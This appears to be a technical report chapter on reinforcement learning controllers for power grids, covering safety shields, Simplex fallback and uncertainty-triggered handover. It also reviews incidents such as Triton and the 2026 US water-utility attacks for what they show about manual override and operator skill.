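Grid Mind is an RL system that a research institute in California developed with funding from State Grid, the Chinese power company. Diao, Shi and colleagues report in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020) that the software was installed in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. It covered the high-voltage grid of one city, Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power plants.

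Every five minutes, the control centre's energy management system sends the policy a snapshot of voltages and power flows. The policy then computes a voltage setpoint for each of the five plants in under 20 milliseconds. If the policy stopped, each generator's own regulator would hold the last setpoint, which would gradually become unsuitable as demand changed.

The policy has to keep every voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 and every line within its rating, while reducing the energy lost in the lines. Engineers express voltages as multiples of the nominal value, so 1.07 on a 220 kV line is about 235 kV. In training, a conventional power-flow program stands in for the grid and calculates the effect of each action. The reward for one step depends on the result:

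| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| A voltage or line is outside its limits | −(overload ÷ 10) − (voltage violation ÷ 100) |
| All within limits, losses lower | 50 − 1,000 × change in losses |
| All within limits, losses up by 2% or more | −100 |
| All within limits, losses otherwise not lower | −1 − 50 × change in losses |

The voltage violation at a bus is (*V* − *V*max) × (*V* − *V*min). At a voltage of 1.08, this is 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011, for a penalty of 0.000011. Correcting that voltage while raising losses by 1% would score −1 − 50 × 0.01 = −1.5. So on a single step, the formula as printed gives a better score for leaving the voltage too high. This seems to have mattered little in Jiangsu, where better voltages and lower losses usually went together, but it shows why a reward can't replace a fixed limit.

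From 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots and found valid controls for 99.41% of them. Voltages were outside the limits in 1,019 snapshots. The policy fully corrected the voltages in 1,014 of these and improved them in the other five. Losses fell by an average of 3.6%.

Those six weeks contain about 12,000 five-minute intervals, so about 40% are missing from the results. The team trained only on snapshots for which the power-flow calculation reached a solution, which may explain some of the gap. If so, the missing cases could include some of the hardest. The team also made extra copies of the snapshots and shuffled them before splitting them into training and test sets, so the test set probably contained many snapshots the policy had trained on.

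Three training processes run side by side, and engineers update the models twice a week. Some processes train offline on stored snapshots, while another starts from the best offline model and continues training on new data. The best-performing model goes into use. Diao and colleagues describe no other test a new model must pass. By comparison, each new version of the I-24 controller runs on live data for about a month before release.

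### Advice or automatic control?

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the original design, in which an agent suggests an action and predicts its result. Human operators then check the suggestion and decide whether to use it. The slide presentation *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) shows the same operator check. Shi and Wang planned for the system to be an "assistant to grid operators" in the medium term and, in the long term, the core of a robot that operates the grid.

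The 2020 paper is less clear about what happened in Jiangsu. It describes the agent as adjusting the generators' setpoints every five minutes, but calls the results numerical simulations on a real grid. It also mentions a separate pilot, then "underway", to apply learned voltage control "in a closed-loop form" by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. If the main system had already had automatic control, the team probably would not have needed that pilot to demonstrate it.

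The Jiangsu results therefore most likely come from an open-loop test or from advice to operators. If so, the 3.6% reduction in losses is a calculated saving, and overriding the system meant ignoring its advice. The published results don't show how operators would take back control from a policy that was changing setpoints by itself.

### The New England evaluation

Di Shi, one of the Grid Mind developers, later worked with ISO New England, which runs the transmission grid in the northeastern United States, to examine operators' concerns about such controllers. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, using three test grids. "Real-world" in the title refers to the third grid model.

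| Test grid | Size | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 14-bus | 14 buses, 5 generators | Errors in the grid model |
| Illinois 200-bus (synthetic) | 200 buses, 49 generators | Errors in the grid model, line outages, unnecessary equipment movements |
| ISO New England's own model | About 21,000 buses, simplified to about 1,200 | Line outages, including some absent from training |

To measure the effect of modelling errors, the team trained agents on grids with incorrect line impedances, then tested them on the correct grid. With random errors of up to 20% on every line, the agents still corrected the voltages but were worse at minimising losses. This is encouraging for safety because any utility's model contains some errors.

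On the New England grid, the agent trained on 20 selected outages of one or two lines. The team then tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 scenarios, and it corrected the voltages with a single action every time. But ten outages are a small sample. A grid with about 3,400 branches has nearly 5.8 million possible pairs of outages, and the team selected the ten test outages instead of searching for the worst ones.

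Most of the training time in the evaluation went on exchanging data with the power-flow program rather than on learning. Training took only 18 minutes on the 14-bus grid and 25 minutes on the 200-bus grid, but Shi and colleagues give no time for the New England model. An agent choosing from 625 fixed combinations of setpoints learned more slowly than one that could choose any value in a range.

Unnecessary movement was a larger problem for operators, who might want to switch off an agent that moves equipment too often even if it fixes every voltage in simulation. The 200-bus grid had 17 transformers with tap changers, mechanical devices that wear out with use. In 2,605 of 10,000 test cases, the agent moved all 17. The team then added a bonus of ε × *N* to the reward, where *N* is the number of devices left unchanged, and movements decreased as ε increased.

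The tests also leave out the first seconds after a fault, because a power-flow program calculates the grid's condition once it has settled, not the swings before it settles. The 2019 Grid Mind paper acknowledges the same limitation.

### Rerouting power

Topology control appeals to grid operators because switching existing equipment usually costs less than paying power plants to change their output. It is difficult because there are so many possible actions. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), Zetto, Schäfer and Huang count 405 possible actions on the 14-bus grid, or 203 after removing duplicates, and a real transmission grid has thousands of buses.

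Most research uses Grid2Op, a simulator used in a series of competitions from 2019 to 2023. An agent has to keep a simulated grid running as demand changes and lines overload. Zetto and colleagues tested agents for up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes a step. An agent that did nothing survived 10.5% of that time on average, and a well-tuned conventional reinforcement learning agent survived 91.8%. Their best agent, which searches through possible sequences of actions before choosing one, survived 98.4%. It starts searching only when a line reaches 98% of its rating, so most of the time it takes no action.

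These scores are good for a competition but too low for a public service. For *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) worked with the Dutch grid operator TenneT on an agent meant to advise control-room staff. The agent completed 965 of 1,000 simulated weeks. If real weeks resembled those scenarios, it would fail about once every 29 weeks.

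Grid operators have since helped to make the tests more realistic. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built partly by staff at RTE (France), National Grid ESO (Britain) and 50Hertz (Germany), adds grid operators' rules and safety constraints. It concludes that existing methods struggle with the physical limits and uncertainty of real grids. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also calls the gap between Grid2Op and real grids a significant challenge.

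In late 2026, learned grid control still seems to be mostly limited to simulation, advice and pilots. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) describes its use on real grids as "limited" because of strict safety requirements. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, September 2026) identifies a related barrier, which is that ordinary RL policies give no indication of when they are unreliable. There is little published evidence of how overrides work on a live grid, though utilities may be running controllers that they have not written about.

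### Simplex: switching to a verified controller

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software without shutting down the equipment. It pairs an advanced controller, which may be a learned one, with a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified.

1. Both controllers read the state of the equipment and compute an action.
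2. A monitor checks whether the simpler controller could still keep the equipment within its limits if it took over at the next check.
3. If so, the advanced controller's action goes ahead.
4. If not, the monitor switches to the simpler controller, which stays in charge until the equipment is well inside the safe region again.

The monitor has to switch before the equipment reaches a limit, because the simpler controller needs time to act. The necessary margin is roughly

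margin = fastest rate of change × (time between checks + response time)

Suppose a voltage can rise by at most 0.002 a minute, the monitor checks every five minutes, and the simpler controller needs another five minutes to stop the rise. The voltage could rise by 0.002 × 10 = 0.02 before it stops, so with a limit of 1.07 the monitor must switch to the simpler controller at 1.05. If it checked every minute, it could wait until 1.058. A slow monitor therefore either leaves the learned controller a narrower voltage range or switches too late.

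Simplex lets engineers use a policy they can't verify, provided they can verify the monitor and the fallback controller. Verifying those is still difficult on a large grid, because the set of states from which the fallback controller can recover changes whenever a line or generator goes out of service.

### Shields that simulate each action

A grid shield has to calculate what an action will do elsewhere on the network, which the chained guards on I-24 do not. Suppose three identical lines run side by side, each rated for 100 megawatts (MW) and carrying 60. If a policy disconnects one, the other two carry 90 MW each, within their ratings. If each line were carrying 70 MW instead, disconnecting one would overload the other two at 105 MW each.

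Malik's shield works like this:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead and calculates each line's loading, its load divided by its rating.
3. If no loading exceeds the limit, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the shield vetoes it and substitutes another action.

The paper's main text and appendix describe the last step differently. In the main text, the shield searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one. In the appendix, it takes no action, which would leave an existing overload in place during an emergency.

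Malik trained policies on the 14-bus grid, then tested them on the same grid with a forced line outage and on a larger simulated grid without retraining. The two-level policy chooses from a short list of simplified actions.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, line outage | Ordinary policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14-bus, line outage | Ordinary policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
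| 14-bus, line outage | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Ordinary policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Shield without two-level policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Two-level policy alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield clearly helped the ordinary policy survive an outage, but peak line loading still averaged 114% of the rating. Malik calls the limit a "hard" constraint, but a shield can only block the policy's actions, so it can't prevent an overload caused by an outage. On the larger grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, even the ordinary policy without a shield, so that test provides no evidence that the shield prevents collapse.

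The 200-step limit also makes survival a weak measure. In Zetto and colleagues' experiments, an agent that did nothing lasted an average of 847 steps on a 14-bus grid, although without the forced outages Malik used. Malik does not include such an agent for comparison. Malik's paper also still contains an instruction to replace its placeholder figures, which is another reason to treat its results as preliminary.

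Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough shield in *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*. Several of them work at the research institute of Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power utility. They simulated a village with no connection to the main grid, powered by a wind turbine, a battery and two diesel-type generators. The policy decides when to start or stop a generator and how fast to charge or discharge the battery.

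Looking one step ahead isn't enough here. A generator that has just received a stop command spends five minutes cooling down and needs another three to warm up before it can deliver normal power. The shield therefore simulates nine minutes after each proposed command, assuming that it will try to start a generator at every later step. It runs two cases:

- Demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record, the policy drains the battery as fast as it can, and the equipment may use its emergency reserves.
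- Demand and wind stay constant, and the reserves are unavailable.

If either case ends in a power shortage, the shield replaces the command with the closest command that avoids the shortage. Suppose demand is 500 kilowatts (kW), wind supplies 200 kW, the battery is nearly empty and both generators are running. One generator could supply the remaining 300 kW, so stopping the other would save fuel. But suppose wind could also fall to 50 kW within eight minutes. A single generator would then have to supply 450 kW, which is more than its emergency maximum of 440 kW, so the shield keeps both running.

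The team tested the controllers on 100 simulated days, using a year of real demand and wind data. With the shield, the policy broke no constraints and used 24% less fuel than rules adapted from a set already in industrial use, with similar battery wear. A policy trained with penalties instead of the shield used more fuel and still caused occasional shortages. Another penalty-based method avoided shortages but also used more fuel. The shield made the policy safer, and also more efficient because the policy didn't have to learn excessive caution.

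When Nekoei and colleagues put random commands through the shield, the village kept its power but the controller performed poorly, so a shielded controller still needs a good policy. The guarantee also depends on the simulation of the equipment being accurate, which the team assumed. The test days ran from February to November, leaving out December and January, when demand in a cold region is likely to be high.

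The design also makes handover easier. It requires the generators to start and stop in the same fixed order that the existing rule-based controller uses, so that if the learned controller fails, the rule-based one takes over a plant in a condition it can manage.

### Handing over when the policy is uncertain

Zhang's method is meant to detect unfamiliar conditions before a bad action causes trouble. It trains several neural networks to predict the long-term result of an action and runs each one several times with random parts switched off. The predictions should differ more in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones.

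At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The networks each predict a range of possible results for it.
3. The software measures how much these ranges disagree.
4. If the disagreement reaches a threshold, a conventional optimiser calculates the action instead.

The disagreement score is

*U* = (1/*B*) × Σ *W*(*P*b, *P*average)²

where *B* is the number of predictions, *P*b is one predicted range, and *W* is the distance between that range and the average one. If each prediction were a single number, *W* would be the ordinary difference. Predictions of −16, −17 and −18 would give a score of (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67, while −10, −17 and −24 would give 32.7. With a threshold of 10, only the second set would trigger a handover. Each network can also predict a wide range because the weather is uncertain. If they all predict the same wide range, the score stays low and the policy remains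 in charge.

To set the threshold, Zhang collected situations in which the policy had done much worse than a reference controller. A threshold set to miss 10% of these situations would trigger a handover in the other 90%.

In the main experiment, the policy controlled 102 generators, 13 batteries, 10 capacitor banks and a transformer over 24-hour runs on a simulated European low-voltage network with 907 buses. Zhang used another simulated network, based on a 20 kV grid, mainly to demonstrate the uncertainty scores.

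| Share of known bad cases the threshold misses | Runs that used the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Constraint cost measures how far voltages and loadings go outside their limits, and the excess is the amount above the reference controller's. The fallback removed most of the excess, but it had to take over in most runs to do so. Zhang tested many deliberately unusual conditions, so ordinary days might need fewer handovers. Even so, a utility would have to maintain an optimiser good enough to run the network for long periods. The learned policy's main advantage over such an optimiser is speed, since it can respond almost immediately while the optimiser has to solve a new problem each time.

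The score is also an imperfect warning: its correlation was 0.61 with lost performance and 0.46 with excess constraint cost, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Simpler tests for unusual data were nearly as good at recognising unfamiliar conditions, but much worse at ranking them by how badly the policy would perform. The policy can still make a confident mistake. If a faulty sensor causes the disagreement, the optimiser may receive the same bad reading and calculate a bad action too.

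### Protective relays

None of these methods replaces protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line, transformer or generator when its electrical measurements become dangerous. A relay measures current or voltage at its own location and signals a circuit breaker to open if the reading is outside its set limits. It does this without approval from the control centre, an operator or a learned controller.

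Many relays act faster when the fault is more severe. One common rule for excessive current is

time = *k* × 0.14 ÷ ((*I*/*I*set)^0.02 − 1) seconds

where *I* is the current, *I*set the level at which the relay starts timing, and *k* an adjustable multiplier. With *k* at 0.1, the relay trips after about one second at twice the set current and after 0.3 seconds at ten times. For the most serious faults, other relays act within hundredths of a second, and the breaker then needs a few more to open.

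Because relays operate independently of the learned controller, a bad setpoint from the controller can't stop a correctly set relay from protecting its equipment. This protection depends on the relay settings, so the controller should have no access to them. However, relays respond to electrical conditions and don't block a harmful command to open a breaker, as attackers demonstrated in Ukraine.

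A relay also protects one piece of equipment, not the whole grid. When it disconnects an overloaded line, the power moves to other lines and may overload them too. When it disconnects a generator because the voltage is too high, the voltage may rise further if that generator was helping to hold it down. Together, these disconnections can cause a blackout even if every relay works as intended.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

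On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission grid operators, attributed the blackout to failures in voltage management and found that several factors led to rapid voltage increases and a cascade of generator disconnections. Its explanation does not involve learned control, but the event is relevant to human override because it happened so quickly.

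The first generators disconnected at 12:32 and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation's summary of the investigators' final report. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW.

In that time, a control-room operator would have to notice the first alarms, work out that they were not isolated faults, choose a response and get it carried out across the grid. A controller on Jiangsu's five-minute cycle would be little help either, because a new snapshot has only a 30% chance of arriving within any given 90 seconds, however quickly the policy can process it.

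People therefore have to make the important decisions beforehand. Operators can set the fallback to take over automatically from the learned controller at a chosen voltage, well before generators start to disconnect, and check that the fallback works under those conditions. Once a cascade has begun, only automatic equipment is fast enough, such as generator regulators and relays that disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid.

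Human control becomes essential again during restoration, which took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Operators have to restart power plants and reconnect the grid piece by piece. Training on an intact grid doesn't cover those conditions, so a policy trained that way should stay off until operators have restored the network and checked its measurements.

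## Incidents in which operators lost control or took over by hand

Operators were taking over from malfunctioning automation long before cities tried learned controllers. Since 2000, operators of sewers, waterworks, power grids and heating networks have at times lost their screens, alarms or control of their pumps, usually because of an attack. The controllers in these incidents ran fixed programs, but the incidents are still useful evidence on human override because a city that switches off a learned controller depends on the same kinds of PLCs, hand switches and staff.

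| Incident | What operators saw | What still worked | Recovery and time | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire sewers, Australia, 2000 | Lost communication, false and missing alarms | Stations the attacker left alone | Arrest of the attacker after about three months | 800,000 litres of sewage spilled |
| Three power distributors, Ukraine, 2015 | Breakers opening by themselves | Breakers at the substations, by hand | Crews closed breakers on site within about six hours | About 225,000 customers without power |
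| Refinery, Saudi Arabia (Triton), 2017 | A trip with no obvious cause | The trip itself | Investigation of the safety system | Lost production |
| Oldsmar waterworks, Florida, 2021 | A chemical setpoint jumping | All controls | Operator reset the value at once | None |
| Aliquippa waterworks, Pennsylvania, 2023 | A political message on a controller | Pumps, by hand | Manual operation | No loss of supply |
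| Muleshoe waterworks, Texas, 2024 | An overflowing tank | Manual operation | 30 to 45 minutes | Wasted water |
| Lviv district heating, Ukraine, 2024 | Wrong temperature readings | Not published | Nearly two days | Over 600 apartment buildings without heat |
| Bremanger dam, Norway, 2025 | Nothing for about four hours | The valve, once someone noticed | About four hours | Extra water released, no injuries |
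| Wind and solar farms, Poland, 2025 | Lost contact with at least 30 sites | Local generation | Not published | No loss of power |
| Small heat and power plant, Poland, 2025 | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Heat supply to customers | Staff reloaded saved programs after a short outage | No loss of heat |
| Minot waterworks, North Dakota, 2026 | Ransomware on the SCADA server | The plant and its gauges | 16 hours of manual procedures | None |
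| Braham waterworks, Minnesota, 2026 | Pump and plant stopped | The water tower | 90 minutes to a couple of hours | A request to save water |

### Fault, mistake or attack?

Operators rarely know at first why equipment is malfunctioning. In Maroochy Shire, Queensland, the contractor that had installed the sewage network's SCADA system spent the first weeks of 2000 investigating unresponsive pumps and lost communication. It realised in March that it was facing an attack, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Maroochy* (2025). The attacker was one of its former engineers. Abrams and Weiss, drawing on court records, call him "a knowledgeable person" in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attacks, notes that he suppressed alarms to the central computer. Staff who trusted their screens therefore had no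 reason to visit a station whose pumps had stopped. Sewage spilled into parks, rivers and a hotel.

Staff at a Polish plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people faced the same uncertainty on 29 December 2025. At about 7 am, the steam turbine and the equipment that treats the plant's process water stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so staff assumed the contractors had made a mistake. CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, later established in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* that attackers had stopped the PLCs and locked the operators out of them.

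At about 7:30, without waiting for a diagnosis, the operators began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading saved copies of the programs. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, which made the investigation harder. The attackers were still active in the plant's network until about 10:10, so they might have undone the repairs. Even so, restoring the process first was probably the right choice in midwinter.

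At Oldsmar, by contrast, an apparent attack may have been a mistake. In February 2021, an operator saw the pointer move on the screen and the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic, rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator changed it back immediately. The county sheriff announced an intrusion, but said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes and that other checks would have caught the problem. In 2023 the former city manager said that an employee had probably caused the change by accident. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The case shows how hard it can be to determine whether an anomaly has a malicious cause, which is the aim of the programme behind Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Oldsmar* (2025).

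The correct response was the same either way. The operator was watching the screen, knew that 11,100 was absurd and had the authority to change it. A value limit in the PLC, like the one in the chlorine example, would have rejected the number even if no operator had been present.

An operator overriding a learned controller will have the same difficulty. A bad dose could come from the policy, a dirty sensor or an intruder, and the operator may have to take over before finding out which.

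### When nobody notices

On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a gate at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone detected and stopped them, according to a Reuters report in ArcticToday. Most of that time passed before anyone noticed the release, which totalled 7,200 cubic metres. Norway's domestic intelligence chief later blamed Russian hackers. The dam mainly serves a fish farm, and its owner alerted the authorities three days after discovering the incident, according to SANS, a security training organisation. SecurityWeek, citing the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reports that the extra water put nobody nearby in danger. The same delay at a dam above a town could have been much more serious. A flow alarm independent of the gate's controls might have cut the delay to minutes.

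In Muleshoe, the overflowing tank made the problem visible from outside. City staff disconnected the affected controller and ran the system manually.

The Lviv incident caused the longest interruption to a public service in the table. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, reported in 2024 that attackers had made heating controllers give inaccurate measurements. The system then circulated cold water to homes in freezing weather. Manual control is of limited use here until someone measures the water temperature another way, because an operator who relies on false readings will make the same mistakes as the controller.

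### Losing the control room but not the plant

On 23 December 2015, dispatchers at Ukrainian power distributors watched on their screens as breakers opened, and couldn't intervene. They could still send crews to the substations, where the breakers worked by hand. The companies restored power the same day, but ran parts of their networks without normal automation for months. A more modern utility with fewer field crews might have needed longer.

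CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* explains that the attack on the Polish wind and solar farms cut communication with the grid operators, who could no longer control the sites remotely. The farms kept producing electricity under local control. The team also warns that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, though losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Local control and the attackers' choice of what to break therefore both limited the damage. On the same day, security software blocked an attack on a larger heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers.

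Minot's waterworks supplies about 80,000 people. When staff found ransomware on its SCADA system in March 2026, they lost the screen that collects all the plant's gauge readings, but the gauges still worked. StateScoop's *Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack* quotes a city spokesperson as saying that staff usually read the gauges by hand and did so more often during the outage. The plant then used an old server until it could prepare a new one.

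### The attacks on American waterworks in July 2026

Four months later, a wave of attacks tested manual operation at many American utilities. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports attacks on more than 100 internet-connected water and wastewater systems, with cases in at least 12 states. US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind the attacks in Minnesota, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

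FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that operators could no longer monitor equipment, and that in some cases the equipment stopped functioning. Some utilities had flooding or lost water pressure. The damage depended on whether the affected PLC only monitored equipment or controlled it, and on whether the utility could switch to manual operation.

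In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, a local operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, reports that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that workers disconnected the compromised equipment, loaded a backup and had the plant running again after 90 minutes. The crew may have used manual control as well as the backup.

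Meanwhile, the town drew on its water tower, Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*. The tower usually holds enough for two days, 32 times as long as a 90-minute repair. That storage mattered as much as the crew's speed in keeping residents supplied.

In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations. They disconnected the PLCs and switched to manual operation. Water levels and quality were unaffected.

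Storage and local crews didn't prevent some customers in Clayton County, near Atlanta, from losing water when a pump station failed at about 1 am on 27 July. Crews restored the pressure by about 4 am, but the utility told people to boil their water until test results came back the next day. WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* reports that the utility suspects a cyberattack but has not confirmed one. In nearby Coweta County, the water authority lost communication with its PLCs and, as a precaution, shut down its automation and ran the system manually, according to WSB-TV.

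According to SecureWorld, CISA says none of the July attacks caused significant disruption. A CISA alert mentions boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", so "significant" seems to mean a long loss of service. A small utility that has to keep staff at its pumps for days might call that significant too.

### Triton and the refinery's safety system

In August 2017, attackers used malicious software, which investigators named Triton, to interfere with the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a Saudi petrochemical refinery. This was much more dangerous than stopping a pump, because the SIS is meant to shut the plant down when the ordinary controls fail.

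The refinery's safety controllers were Tricons, made by Schneider Electric. Each Tricon runs the same program on three processors and compares their results, so that one faulty processor can't cause a wrong decision. Suppose each processor independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least two are wrong together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. This arithmetic applies only to independent faults. If someone loads the same bad program into all three processors, they will agree with one another and all be wrong.

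Schneider's director of cybersecurity, Andrew Kling, says in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* that the attackers apparently had access to the safety system and developed their software over several weeks. On 4 August the software caused an error, which the Tricon equipment detected. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes this as a failed validation of the controller's code. The safety system then shut down the plant.

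So the refinery shut down because its safety system had detected a fault in itself, not because a pressure or temperature had become dangerous. A fail-safe design should do this, because otherwise a hazardous process would keep running with protection that may no longer work.

Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* concludes that the attackers tripped the plant by accident while trying to change the safety logic so that it would respond wrongly in an emergency. For example, if a vessel is safe up to 50 bar and the SIS should trip at 40, an attacker could raise the trip point to 60 and the plant would still run normally, with nothing unusual on the operators' screens. The change would matter only when the pressure rose too high, and by then it would be too late to discover it. The attackers' mistake contributed as much to the outcome at the refinery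 as the fail-safe design did.

There had also been a warning before the trip on 4 August. Julian Gutmanis, one of the investigators, later said that part of the plant had shut down in June and that the supplier had blamed an ordinary equipment fault. As in Maroochy Shire, a plausible technical explanation gave the attackers more time. A trip that nobody can explain should lead to a check of the safety program itself before the plant restarts.

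#### The key switch

A Tricon has a physical key switch. Engineers can load a new program when the switch is set to "program", but not when it is set to "run", where the controller only carries out its existing program. The "run" setting would have blocked the reprogramming, but Control Global reports that someone at the refinery had allegedly left the switch in "program".

The key switch is a strong safeguard because nobody can turn it through a network. A hand-off-auto switch on a pump has the same advantage. But engineers have to turn the key to "program" for every legitimate change, and one of them will eventually forget to turn it back. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore advised plants to display an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in "program", and to remove the key and store it securely.

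A Schneider representative quoted in Control Global's *Triconex technology making safety yet more profitable* said that following the user guide would have prevented the attack. His claim fits the account of the key switch, but his company supplied the equipment. The claim also makes prevention depend heavily on one habit at a plant whose system was, by his account, 17 years old.

In July 2026, the FBI and EPA gave water utilities similar advice about the key switches on their PLCs. They added that engineers should check the program before turning the switch to "run", because that setting locks in whatever program the controller holds, including one an attacker has already altered.

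#### How separate is the safety system?

The refinery had separate safety controllers, but Chemical Processing reports that the attackers reached them through the plant's ordinary control system, which was connected to the safety system "in some manner". Separate sensors and processors protect against random failures in the ordinary controls, but not against someone who can use those controls to reach the safety program. The computer that engineers use to change the program has to be separate too. Under the Canadian advice, laptops that have used any other network should also be cleaned before they join the safety network.

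Complete isolation would prevent operators from seeing the state of the safety system on their normal screens, which they want to do. A link that physically carries data in only one direction can provide this view without letting any command back in. The same link could signal a trip to a learned controller, but the controller should have no means of changing a trip limit, resetting a trip or bypassing a sensor. The standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 contain more detailed rules on separation.

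The attack in Poland raised the same concern about power grids. CERT Polska found two cases in which attackers left protective relays unable to restart. Generation continued, but the damaged relays could no longer have disconnected a fault. Keeping a learned controller away from relay settings is therefore not enough to protect the relays, because an intruder may reach them another way.

### What manual operation needs

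Small utilities have few people to run equipment by hand. Chris Hughes, whom McLaughlin quotes, is one of two water and wastewater operators in Cavendish, Vermont. Plymouth had 16 affected sites. If a visit to each took 20 minutes, including the drive, one person would need more than five hours to visit them all once. Four people could reach every site every 80 minutes, but a sewage station that fills in an hour would still overflow between visits. The four would also have no time for other work and would need another shift to relieve them.

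This is one reason a city should have an automatic fallback controller below the learned one. Without it, switching off a learned controller that covers 50 sites could require manual work at all of them at once.

People also need a way to bypass a failed controller, such as the hand-off-auto switch on a pump. Equipment that needs constant rapid adjustment, like a steam turbine, can't run under manual control. Staff at the Polish plant needed clean copies of the PLC programs instead. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to check a backup for malicious changes before loading it. For a learned controller, the equivalent would be copies of an earlier approved policy and of the fallback controller's program and settings, stored on a machine that the live system can't alter.

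Operators who take manual control need to know the real state of the process. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a federal advisory from July 2026 warning that attackers had changed PLC programs so that systems could become unsafe while operators saw normal displays and got no alarm. One victim told the FBI that it had found discrepancies in the programs at several sites. In that situation, operators need a check that doesn't depend on the display. Minot's staff could read gauges in the plant, and a water operator can test chlorine in a sample with a hand-held kit. On I-24, cameras provided a similar check when they caught slow traffic that the radar had missed.

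Finally, staff need practice. The FBI and EPA recommend regularly testing manual operation, backups and standby systems. ASIS International reports that Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, has called for federal money for manual controls, physical safety mechanisms and regularly exercised response plans. Minot's staff were well practised at reading gauges but less so at managing the emergency, and the city manager later said he wished he had called his crisis team together sooner.

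Utilities need these preparations for ordinary faults as well as attacks. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* (2025) describes how a computer problem in Golden Valley led to a shutdown and a boil-water advisory in three suburbs. The suburbs had already been seeking a study of their shared water system.

### Does automation erode the skill to take over?

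In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation weakens the skills it depends on in an emergency. Her argument has several steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the situations they didn't foresee.
2. An operator who seldom controls the process by hand gets slower and less precise at it.
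3. The operator also loses track of the current state of the process. Someone controlling it by hand already knows what it has been doing for the past hour, while someone called in by an alarm has to work this out first.
4. Operators take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than in normal operation, not less.

She added that people are poor at watching a reliable system for rare failures. She also noted that the first generation of supervisors benefits from skills learned before automation, which their successors may never have had. The most reliable automatic systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

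A plant like Drayton Valley's could gradually lose the operators who know how to set coagulant doses by hand. In the first year with a dosing agent, operators still remember how much coagulant the river needs in spring. Ten years later, the operator who shuts the agent off may never have chosen a dose during snowmelt.

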